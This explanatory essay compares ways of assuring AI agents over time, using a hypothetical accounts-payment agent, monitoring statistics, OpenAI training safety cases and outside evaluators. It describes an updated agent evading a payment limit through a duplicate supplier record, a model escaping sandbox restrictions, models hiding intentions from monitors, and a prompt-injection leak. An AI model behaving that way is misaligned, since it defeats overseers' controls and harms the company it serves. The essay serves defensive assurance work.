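The number of payments the gateway holds is harder to interpret. If managers usually see about fifteen requests a week and then see none, the suppliers may have sent only small invoices, or the gateway may have stopped holding payments. After a week with no requests, someone should send a test payment above the limit to check that the gateway holds it.

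### The same claim through a model update

On Monday 5 October the company plans to replace the agent's model with a newer one. Four more steps follow.

5. **Detect the change.** Each morning a program compares the versions in use, or due for installation, with those in the evidence list. It reports the new model. A supplier's announcement would do as well, if someone reads it.
6. **Find the claims that depend on it.** The program looks for evidence that names the old model and finds two items, the attempts to reach the bank and the simulated weeks. It marks both as uncertain. The review of the gateway's code doesn't mention a model, so it stands.
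7. **Gather new evidence.** The company leaves the old model in live use while the team tests the new one. The new agent fails to reach the bank from its sandbox, as the old one did. But in 3 of the 50 simulated weeks it behaves differently. The gateway holds a payment to Hansen Paper, and the agent, instead of waiting, finds a second record under "Hansen Paper Ltd" and pays the invoice there. The gateway adds up payments by record, so it lets this one through.
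8. **Restore, narrow or withdraw the claim.** The team can't restore the old wording for the new model. It can narrow the claim to suppliers with a single record, and the gateway can send every payment to the others to a manager. Once staff have merged the duplicate records and the agent has passed the simulated weeks again, the team restores the full claim with a new date and configuration.

The duplicate records already existed in March, but the old model happened never to use them, so the claim rested on an assumption that was false from the start. The team should also review the statements since March and add up payments by company registration number. If the nightly comparison used the same supplier register as the gateway, it would not have caught a split payment, which is one reason to check how independent two pieces of evidence are.

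If the search found a supplier that had received 13,000 euros in a week without approval, the team would have to withdraw the claim for the whole period in which the fault existed. After merging the records, the team could make a new claim, but only from that day on.

If the company had installed the new model on Monday without tests, the claim would have lost its support, even if the agent had respected the limit all week. The owner would have had to either run the agent on trust or ask a manager to approve every payment. Some systems automatically reduce the agent's permissions when a claim loses its support.

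The cycle takes staff time, mostly in step 7. The simulated weeks and the sandbox attempts can run overnight, but a person has to look at the three strange weeks and work out what the agent did. The list of dependencies matters partly for this reason, because without one a team would either repeat everything after each update out of caution or repeat nothing because it was too busy.

### What each kind of evidence supports

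An agent in use produces several kinds of evidence, and it is easy to ask too much of any one of them.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs | Which actions went through the gateway, and which rule decided each | Actions by other routes |
| Refused actions | The gateway still stops what it should; the agent's attempts have or haven't changed | Whether the permitted actions were right |
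| Repeated evaluations | The current version does as well as an earlier one on the same tasks | Situations outside the tests |
| Human review of samples | Whether individual decisions made sense | Rare failures that no sample happened to include |
| Incident reports | A claim or an assumption was false at least once | What happened in cases nobody reported |
| Configuration records | Which of the other evidence still applies | Changes that nobody recorded |

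Action logs count as evidence only if the agent can't edit them. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts where nobody can change them once they are written, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Lee and colleagues also want operational records to be recent and traceable to a version of the system. A log that lists 60,000 payments without recording which model made them is of little use after an update, because nobody can separate the old agent's record from the new one's.

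Refusals are probably the most neglected item. Each one is a live test of the gateway, and together they show what the agent tries to do. If the new model makes four times as many requests above the limit as the old one, the gateway may stop them all and the weekly limit may still hold, but the assumption that the agent waits for approval looks much weaker. The team should find out why these requests increased before the agent finds something the gateway does not cover.

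Repeated evaluations need both fixed and new tests. Fixed tests let a team compare versions, but a team that reruns only the March forgeries for two years learns nothing about newer frauds. New tests can come from incidents, as they did at OpenAI after its long-running model got around its restrictions.

People who review samples can judge things that no rule covers, such as whether the company would plausibly buy the goods on an invoice. One confirmed incident report can defeat a safety claim, but a month without reports does not confirm it, because suppliers who were overpaid may have kept quiet.

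Configuration records prove nothing about behaviour, but every other row in the table depends on them.

### A robot in a nuclear store

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) divides assurance into three phases: design time, runtime and evolution time (when engineers modify a system already in use). Its example is a robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility. The robot drives to four points in a fixed order, measures radiation at each, keeps out of forbidden zones and ends its mission if the battery runs low.

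A program called the safety wrapper sits between the robot's navigation software and its motors, much as the gateway sits between the agent and the bank. The robot patrols at full speed when radiation is low. The wrapper slows the robot when radiation rises above one threshold, and above a second, higher threshold stops it in place until someone retrieves it. While the robot is slowed or stopped, the wrapper ignores the operator's commands.

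At design time, engineers build mathematical models of the robot and check them with two tools. FDR4 examines every state a model can reach. It checked all 209 states in the wrapper's model and confirmed that the wrapper can't get stuck and always responds to the same events in the same way. PRISM calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. A plug-in then turns the PRISM results into a diagram of the assurance case, with each property as a claim and its result as evidence. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the list of properties, the plug-in runs PRISM again and redraws the diagram.

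Some claims can't be settled during design. Engineers label each of these in the diagram with either an assumption for a program to monitor while the robot operates or a minimum confidence score, such as 0.95. If the assumption fails or the score falls below the minimum, the claim reopens.

The third phase begins with an update or a persistent alarm. The team gathers the changes, the logs, any incident reports and the reopened claims, and sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Each claim also has an estimate of the effort needed to renew its evidence. The team decides where to start based on these estimates and each claim's importance for safety. A computer can rerun the proofs that take little effort, while people re-examine the difficult claims.

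This is the most complete published account of the cycle among the frameworks here, and the accounts team's "uncertain" label follows it. But Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the first phase. They leave the runtime monitors and the automatic analysis of changes to future work, and engineers still insert the labels and connect the FDR4 results by hand. The example therefore doesn't test whether a claim would reopen when it should. The paper also names three candidate methods for calculating the confidence score without settling on one.

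One of the robot's properties shows a risk of automating the paperwork. Its description says that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into the slower mode, but its formula requires only that the robot be in that mode during a warning at some point in the mission. A robot that failed to switch modes for ten warnings and switched for the eleventh would pass. The plug-in would update the diagram after every change, but the diagram would still support a weaker claim than readers think it does.

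### A pattern for systems that keep changing

Lee and colleagues (2026) take the problem from the other end. They assume that the system will change and provide a reusable outline for the argument that it "remains acceptably safe after update U". The outline has four parts:

- The update followed a formal procedure, which includes a way to go back to the previous version.
- On safety tests, the new version shows no statistically significant decline compared with the old one.
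- Safety performance indicators, which are live measurements tied to particular claims, stay within bounds that the team declared in advance.
- An audit trail shows that someone reviewed and approved the revised safety case.

For the accounts agent, the procedure would require the company to keep the old model available for two weeks. The company would use the simulated weeks and the forged invoices for the comparison, and keep the indicators the team has already set. The last part is a dated signature. The procedure requires no formal mathematics, so it is more practical than the robot framework for most owners of agents.

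Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. Suppose each new version catches 1% fewer forgeries than the one before, a difference too small for the tests to detect. Every comparison would pass, but after ten updates the agent would catch almost 10% fewer forgeries than the one management approved. The team can prevent this by also comparing each version with the one from March. The indicators would help too, if their bounds stayed the same across releases.

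Tests may also show no significant decline only because there were too few of them to detect one. The pattern still lacks a worked example, because the paper's case study, a government system for scoring tenders, uses a different pattern, which compares the AI with human reviewers.

Both frameworks are typical of the field in this respect. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put principles for responsible AI into practice in working systems. They found many monitors, audit logs and approval gates, but these rarely formed a closed loop in which a signal from the running system reaches the evidence and then a person accountable for it. Many studies offered designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic use. The two reviewers often disagreed about which studies to include and settled these cases by discussion, so another team might have chosen a somewhat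 different set.

### Safety cases for training at OpenAI

In the AI industry, a safety case has usually been an argument for releasing a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both use the term this way. Habli also worked on the dynamic safety cases of 2015.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, moves the argument to an earlier stage: reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be required "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

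The word "continuing" connects the proposal to continuous assurance. A model changes throughout training, so a reviewer has no fixed configuration to approve. The safety claim has to be about the training run, including the sandbox that contains the model and the people who watch it. That claim can lapse partway through the run.

According to The Indian Express, the technical guidelines cover the model's behaviour, containment and monitoring. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model recognises tests, with set thresholds at which the run may not continue. They should attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model from the current run. Graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions from the monitors.

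Under the guidelines, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. If a model later proves misaligned, developers should be able to find everything they used it for, such as data it generated or answers it graded, which extends the search for dependent claims to the model's products.

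OpenAI was already using a rule of this kind in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes monitors that examine the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

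The August rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is appropriate when a wrong guess could let a model loose on the internet. However, the rule depends on someone being awake to apply it. The automatic pause proposed in September doesn't, but an acknowledgement shows only that a person has seen the alert, so a developer would benefit from having both.

The proposal has clear limits. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The reviewers are senior staff at the company that wants the model. Giving each of them a veto helps if at least one is willing to use it. Lowering managers' performance ratings after incidents could encourage them to prevent incidents,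 but also to avoid classifying events as incidents.

By November OpenAI said it had put part of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and on controls across the whole system. Evidence that was enough for the research stage may therefore be of little use for the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

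An incident at OpenAI shows what withdrawing such a claim involves. The company's research environment was supposed to keep models in training off the open internet, but on 20 September a model got limited access through a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a central control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds, without relying on each research team to write its own off switch.

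OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. As long as the attacking models are at least as capable as the ones in training, their failures are current evidence that the sandbox is secure. Once a stronger model enters training, the earlier failures are weaker evidence, and OpenAI has to repeat the attacks with that model.

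## How much the ongoing evidence can prove

By October the accounts agent has handled about two million tasks, all of them logged. For common errors, more data generally gives a more precise estimate of the error rate. If the agent misreads 2% of invoice numbers, checking 1,000 invoices places the rate between about 1% and 3%, and checking 10,000 places it between 1.7% and 2.3%. But the violations that worry the finance director are much rarer. For those, the size of the log matters less than how many entries somebody checks, how good the check is, and who keeps the record.

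### Finding a rare violation in a sample

Suppose one action in 10,000 breaks a rule, which is about one violation a day if each task involves one action. An employee picks 1,000 actions at random and compares each with its invoice. Each has a 0.9999 chance of following the rules, so the chance that all 1,000 do is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. The employee therefore has only about a 10% chance of finding any violation.

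| Actions checked | Chance of finding at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

The last row applies the rule of three again, this time to live work instead of tests. At two minutes a check, 30,000 checks take 1,000 hours. The calculation doesn't use the size of the log, so doubling the log adds no evidence if the employee still checks 1,000 entries.

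The company can catch more violations by checking the actions most likely to be wrong. If the agent makes 200 first payments to new account numbers each day, one person can check them all in under seven hours and should catch most violations of that kind. This works only for violations that someone expected, so the team should also keep a small random sample, which gives a simple estimate of the overall violation rate as well.

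All of this assumes that the employee recognises a violation when they see one. Dolin and others, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that the correct answers needed to judge live output are often late, costly or unavailable. For example, an invoice for goods that never arrive looks proper until the delivery date passes.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector can examine every action instead of a sample, but most of its alarms can still be false when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of a million actions are violations, and the detector catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of proper actions. It would flag 90 violations and 9,999 proper actions, so only about 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms would be correct.

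| Proper actions wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90% |

Catching more violations hardly changes this. A detector that caught all 100 violations would still be right in only 1% of its alarms, because the false ones come from the far larger number of proper actions. Running the detector for another year doesn't help either, since true and false alarms grow in proportion. A 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic for a general rule, since those that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged 29% of harmless runs.

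A second check on each flagged action helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would also flag 81 of the violations and 100 of the proper actions, so about 45% of the remaining alarms would be real violations. Independence is hard to get, though, because a crumpled invoice in an unusual format may cause errors in both detectors.

Even the first detector is useful. An action it flags is about 90 times as likely to be a violation as one picked at random. Staff who review its 100 or so alarms a day find a violation on most days. If they checked the same number of random actions each day, they would find one about every 100 days. The difficulty is keeping staff attentive, because someone who has opened 99 proper invoices in a row may not look closely at the next one.

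### Detection delay and gradual drift

Detection delay is the time between a violation and when someone who can act on it learns of it. If there is one violation a day and a random tenth of each day's actions is checked, the first discovery takes ten days on average. By then there have been about ten violations. If violations are ten times rarer, the average wait is 100 days.

A delay matters less when someone can still repair the harm. Staff can correct a misfiled invoice after ten days, but a thief will probably have moved a stolen payment within a day. The nightly comparison with the bank's statements shortens the delay to hours for some violations.

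Gradual change can go unnoticed much longer. Suppose the gateway flags any invoice more than 5% higher than the supplier's previous one. A supplier who raises every weekly invoice by 2% never triggers the rule, and after a year charges 2.8 times as much.

The agent itself can drift in the same way. Suppose it normally refers 5% of invoices to staff as doubtful, and this share falls by 0.05 percentage points a day as its notes fill up with reassuring remarks about suppliers. After 60 days it refers only 2%. The team could watch for this in several ways:

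- **Comparison with the day before.** An alert for any change of more than one percentage point will almost never fire, because the daily change is a twentieth of that.
- **A fixed floor.** An alert for any share below 4% fires after about three weeks.
- **A running total.** Each day the program adds the shortfall below 5%, minus an allowance of 0.2 points for ordinary variation, and never lets the total fall below zero. An alert at a total of one point fires on about the tenth day, when the share is still 4.5%.

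The running total, which factories use to control quality, catches slow change because small shortfalls add up. It would still miss a permanent fall from 5% to 4.85%, which lies inside the allowance. It also can't identify the cause of a fall, which could be that suppliers have started sending clearer invoices.

Both the floor and the running total need a trustworthy starting figure, but the workshop participants Rao and colleagues quote said that baselines and thresholds were often missing. One asked how drift can be measured if monitoring quickly leads to a correction. If the accounts team edits the agent's instructions every time the referral share dips, the share will stay near 5%, even if the agent is now referring the wrong invoices.

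Some violations produce no unusual measurement at any step. Kaptein and colleagues describe a customer service agent that opens a support ticket containing planted instructions and then discloses account data in its reply. Opening tickets and answering customers are both normal work, so thresholds on either activity would not reveal the leak.

### What a clean record leaves out

A log contains only what the software is set up to record, so payments that bypass the gateway don't appear in its log. Rao and colleagues report the same problem on a larger scale. Organisations struggle to combine logs from systems that run in many places, know little about what outside applications do with their data, and often don't know which AI services their employees use through personal accounts. Recording more detail at the gateway would not solve any of these problems.

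Enforcement also changes the evidence. If the gateway stores only completed payments, its log looks the same whether the agent attempted no forbidden payments last month or 400. Six months without a breach is evidence that the gateway is reliable, but it gives management almost no evidence of how the agent would behave if the weekly limit were raised to 20,000 euros. Recording refused attempts would help only partly, because each refusal changes what the agent does next.

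Frequent small failures are a poor guide to rare serious ones, because their causes often differ. Suppose an agent misreads invoice numbers because the photographs are blurred. Better photographs could halve its total errors without making it any less likely to be tricked into sending the customer list to a stranger.

To establish with 95% confidence that such leaks happen less than once in ten years, the company would need about 30 years of operation without one, with no changes to the agent or its surroundings. Evidence about grave failures therefore has to come mostly from sources other than its operating record, such as staged attacks and inspection of the controls.

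### What NIST's study of monitoring found

Rao and colleagues' report (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) surveys what practitioners find difficult about monitoring. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop quotations by topic, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same headings.

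This produced the six monitoring categories, from functionality to large-scale impacts, and a list of problems for each. Five groups of problems applied to every category.

| Area | What participants and papers reported | The same problem in the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | No agreed standards for what to measure, or for what to do about an anomaly | The team has to invent its own thresholds |
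| Visibility | Developers, hosts and users each have only part of the information | The company can't inspect the model's training data |
| Pace | New features arrive before anyone can monitor them, and human reviewers can't keep up | A software supplier adds a refund function overnight |
| Incentives | Competition rewards speed, and organisations gain little by reporting incidents | A manager delays reporting an overpayment until after the budget review |
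| Resources | Computing, staff time and qualified experts are expensive | Nobody has time to review 100 alarms a day |

Workshop participants talked more about how people interact with AI systems, while a larger share of the literature excerpts concerned security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting the human side, but the difference could also reflect who attended the workshops.

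The study records views and does not measure how well monitoring works. It doesn't report how many violations monitors miss, how long they take to find one, or whether organisations that monitor more have fewer incidents. The quotations are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether a complaint came from a company with years of experience or one that had just started. An assurance team can still use the list as a set of questions to ask about its own monitoring.

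Direct tests of monitoring are rarer, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published one in October 2026. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. Three weeks of deliberate attack can reveal gaps that much longer normal use would not, because ordinary work may never expose them.

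### Who keeps the record

Evidence about a system is weaker if the system can influence it. Dykstra treats the production and use of evidence as something attackers may target, and warns that an AI system's fluent explanation of its own action can become a substitute for evidence. If the accounts agent writes "I checked the account number against the register", that sentence proves only that the model produced it. The register's record of a query at that time is better evidence, because the agent didn't write it.

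Employees can also alter logs, so the company should make any change detectable. A common method is to store in each log entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different code. If someone edits Monday's payment entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry, and they would have to recompute the hash in every later entry to hide the edit. If the company also sends the latest hash to its auditor each night, even someone with full control of the log can't rewrite earlier days unnoticed.

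This protects entries only after someone has written them, so it doesn't correct false entries or fill in missing ones. The person in control can also still rewrite any entries made since the last hash went to the auditor. The company therefore still needs the nightly comparison with the bank's statements.

A detailed log also creates a privacy risk. The accounts agent's log may quote invoices that name customers, so it would hold a second copy of data the company has forbidden the agent to send out. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its users, according to research by Chan and others cited by Rao and colleagues. Personal data and promises to business customers can also prevent a company from sharing its logs with people who could check them.

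Privacy and tamper protection can conflict, because deleting a customer's details from a chained log breaks the chain. One solution is to keep the details in a separate file and log only a hash of the details combined with a random number, which makes them hard to guess from the hash. The company can later delete the details and the random number without breaking the chain. It can then no longer check what the details were, so it should decide in advance how long an auditor might need them.

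The hardest problem arises when an organisation reports on itself. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring after so many compliance failures. Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in such reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

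The August edition did better, though not perfectly. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report understated how much Anthropic's development was accelerating, which readers could not have known from that report alone.

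### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Both companies have since started programmes, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic went first, announcing employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators start with less access and may need approval to publish.

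OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a specific task, and some of the engagements are short, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
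| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with access limited to the task |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
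| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics think OpenAI's version falls well short of the promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the evaluators have no access to the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

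Apollo also faces restrictions on what it can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms under which Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Thezvi also objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is a serious omission because an outsider can hardly check that without seeing how staff make decisions.

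Anthropic's terms with METR are much closer to the original promise, but they don't solve the problem of redaction. METR's separate November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The study drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on staff interviews, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

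Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said the study began before the September pledge and is separate from it. His reasons for the redactions are plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is competent and independent, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

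Some evaluators are more independent than others. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic has also named Accenture, a business partner, as an evaluator and will pay for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they review. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, who may be reluctant to risk losing access.

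Even an evaluator who worked inside an AI company and could read every file would be limited by immature methods. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results reveal much beyond the settings of the test.

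### When weak evidence is enough

A company can still use evidence that falls short of proof. How much evidence it needs depends on the decision it has to make.

Suppose the detector whose alarms are right 0.9% of the time flags a payment of 4,000 euros. If a forged payment loses the whole sum, the expected loss is about 36 euros. Checking the invoice takes five minutes and costs perhaps four euros, so it is worthwhile even though the alarm is almost certainly false. Stopping all payments for a day because of that alarm would make no sense. If ten alarms in an hour concern the same new account number, the company can hold payments to that account while someone phones the supplier, and let other payments continue.

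Evidence against a claim can also count much more heavily than evidence for it. A single confirmed overpayment, for example, disproves the claim about the weekly limit. OpenAI paused its long-running model because of failures in limited internal use. METR's finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold is likewise a good enough reason to re-examine them, since waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

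The argument for pausing an agent on weak evidence has limits. Each pause delays payments to suppliers, and if a company stops its agent for every weak signal, staff will soon switch off the alarms. A fraudster could also trigger false alarms to keep the reviewers busy or to block a competitor's payments. Evidence that justifies stopping an agent may also be far too weak to justify restarting it. If the company pauses the accounts agent over a suspected leak and finds no violations in a random sample of 1,000 actions, it has learned very little, because a sample of that size would probably contain none even if the agent committed one every day.

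## Whether the three approaches can replace one another

For a single rule, one approach can make the others almost unnecessary. If every payment goes through a gateway that identifies suppliers correctly, the weekly limit holds whichever model the agent uses, and the company gains little by testing each new model against that limit. But an agent's work involves many rules, and it can do some kinds of harm without breaking any of them.

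### The case for each as the main control

A review that blocks an agent's deployment prevents every harm the agent could have caused, including harms nobody had thought of. Neither runtime enforcement nor continuous assurance can do that, which is the best argument for putting review first. Few writers on agents make this argument outright. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* comes close when it warns that filtering actions at runtime usually can't make an agent safe if its owner gave it too many tools. In its example of a purchasing agent, a list of approved suppliers is far easier to enforce when the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

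The same paper sorts requirements by the kind of control that suits them rather than putting review in charge. A requirement suits runtime enforcement when the necessary facts are available before the action, the rule is clear-cut, and a later correction would come too late. Human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros meets these conditions, but fair ranking of suppliers does not, so the paper leaves fair ranking to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. *Beyond Task Success* applies a similar test and calls many requirements that fail it "misplaced" runtime rules.

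The argument for runtime enforcement is that it can stop an action before it does harm. Kaptein and colleagues consider it necessary for any rule that depends on an agent's earlier actions. In an example from an article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, an employee asks an internal assistant to summarise a sensitive transaction, and the assistant draws on documents the employee isn't cleared to read. A good log helps investigators afterwards, but by then the employee has read the summary. According to the article, most companies can record such events but can't yet interrupt them.

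Continuous assurance can pick up problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a slow change in which invoices the agent questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues for monitoring because a working agent may no longer behave as it did when its owner approved it. It calls for monitoring that runs independently of the agent and doesn't rely on the agent's own reports. It also calls for the power to correct the problems that monitoring finds, so it doesn't support relying on assurance alone. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating agents, likewise describes runtime assurance as necessary but no substitute for the evidence that explains why a system intervened.

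Several of these writers have a commercial interest. The papers by Kaptein and colleagues and by Bhadane and colleagues both have authors affiliated with companies that develop runtime controls. Shajari, who proposes joining assurance to enforcement, has two pending patent applications in the area. Firms that sell audits have a similar interest in point-in-time review. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they may help explain why so many recent papers conclude by presenting new software.

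### Four hard cases

The table compares the approaches on four problems that the company could plausibly face.

| Case | Point-in-time review | Runtime enforcement | Continuous assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irreversible payment to a fraudster | Before release, can find that no rule checks account numbers; can't recognise a forgery that arrives later | Stops the payment before it leaves, if a rule covers it | Finds the fraud after the money has gone; can help prevent the next one |
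| Another firm's agent that supplies logs but can't be intercepted | Before the contract, can reject the agent or limit its access | Can't stop the agent's actions; can limit the money and data the company gives it | Finds bad actions when someone reads the log, if the log is complete |
| Advice that slowly gets worse | Sets a standard; finds the decline at the next review | Finds nothing, because each answer is permitted | Finds the decline after some months of sampling |
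| A model replaced overnight | The approval no longer fits, but may stay in force | Keeps applying its rules; doesn't detect poorer judgement | Finds the change at the next version check; testing the new model takes longer |

### The irreversible payment

Suppose a forged invoice for 9,000 euros arrives in June, in the name of a real supplier but with a fraudster's account number. The amount is within the weekly limit. If the gateway takes account numbers from the supplier register, the money can't go to the fraudster. Otherwise the payment goes out, and the nightly comparison finds nothing wrong because the log and the bank's statement show the same amount and account. The company may not learn of the fraud until the real supplier asks for its money.

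Runtime enforcement therefore has to be the main control for irreversible actions, and it should be stricter than for actions that staff can undo. At the same level of doubt, Bhadane and colleagues' design lets a reversible action proceed under observation but sends an irreversible one to a person. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which proposes a governance design for agents in regulated finance, warns that low scores on other risks should not offset an agent's access to payments or its right to take irreversible actions.

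Enforcement alone works only if someone has thought of the necessary rule. A reviewer who had asked in March what happens when an invoice has a new account number could have prevented the loss. Once the fraud is discovered, the assurance team can search for other payments to unfamiliar accounts and get the missing rule added.

### The agent that nobody can intercept

Suppose the company hires a freight firm whose agent rebooks late deliveries and accepts surcharges on the company's behalf. The freight firm runs the agent and sends the company a log every night. ISACA's article says that intervention "may be difficult or impossible" when a provider doesn't expose the steps its system takes. Bhadane and colleagues similarly say that their controller can't prevent actions that bypass it.

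The company can still enforce limits on its own side. It could give the freight firm a prepaid account of 2,000 euros and refill it only after an employee has read the log. The agent can then waste at most 2,000 euros between refills, even if the log is false. This cap does not stop any particular surcharge or prevent other harm, such as the agent sending a delivery to the wrong city.

The company has to rely on assurance for those actions. The log comes from the firm whose agent it describes, so the assurance team should compare it with delivery receipts and the carriers' invoices. If the team finds a problem, it may only be able to complain, stop refilling the account or end the contract.

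Review matters more for another firm's agent than for the company's own, because the company has much more bargaining power before it signs the contract. At that point it can demand a way to approve large surcharges, or choose a different firm. But a review alone would leave it with only a promise about how the agent behaved before the contract began.

### Advice that slowly gets worse

The company's agent now also advises customers on service contracts. In March, reviewers rate 95% of its answers as good. The share then falls by one percentage point a month, perhaps because the agent's notes fill with outdated prices and conditions. No answer breaks a rule, so the gateway doesn't stop any of them.

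Suppose staff rate a random 100 answers each month and raise an alarm if ten or more are poor. If 95% of answers are still good, chance alone would cause an alarm in about 3% of months. With the decline, the chance of an alarm within four months is about two in three. If the agent advises 1,000 customers a month, about 100 more of them will have received poor advice by the end of those four months than at the March rate. A yearly review would find the problem after about 780 more had.

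Assurance is the best of the three here, but it is slow, and it depends on the review to define good advice so that staff can rate it consistently. It also doesn't correct anything by itself. After an alarm, the company could have a person approve every recommendation until the agent's notes are corrected, but the email gateway would have to enforce that.

### The model replaced overnight

At two in the morning, the provider replaces the accounts agent's model without notice. The agent handles 10,000 tasks a day at a steady rate, so if the company checks versions at eight, the new model will already have handled 2,500. The weekly limit has held. Nobody has tested whether the new model still catches forged invoices, and the approval from March, which names the old model, has not stopped the new one from working.

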